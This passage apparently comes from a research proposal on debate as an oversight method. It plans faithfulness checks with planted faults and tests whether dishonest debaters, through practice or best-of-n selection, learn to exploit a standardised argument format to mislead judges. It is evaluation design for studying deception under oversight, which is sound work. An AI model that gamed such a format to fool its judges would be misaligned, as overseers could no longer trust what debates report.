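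Readers who played no part in the rewriting could measure faithfulness by comparing each list with its original and counting added premises, changed meanings and lost qualifications. The researchers could also plant faults, for example by deleting "unless the city heats the deck", and see how many the readers and the judges catch. If the readers miss most of the planted faults, a low count of real ones is weak evidence that the lists are faithful.

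Even a good result would apply only to debaters who had not adapted to the standard form. The researchers would then have to let debaters practise with it, or generate many versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive, as Khan and colleagues did. New judges would decide these debates in both formats. If the dishonest side gains more from practice with the standard form than with free text, debaters have found a weakness in the form.
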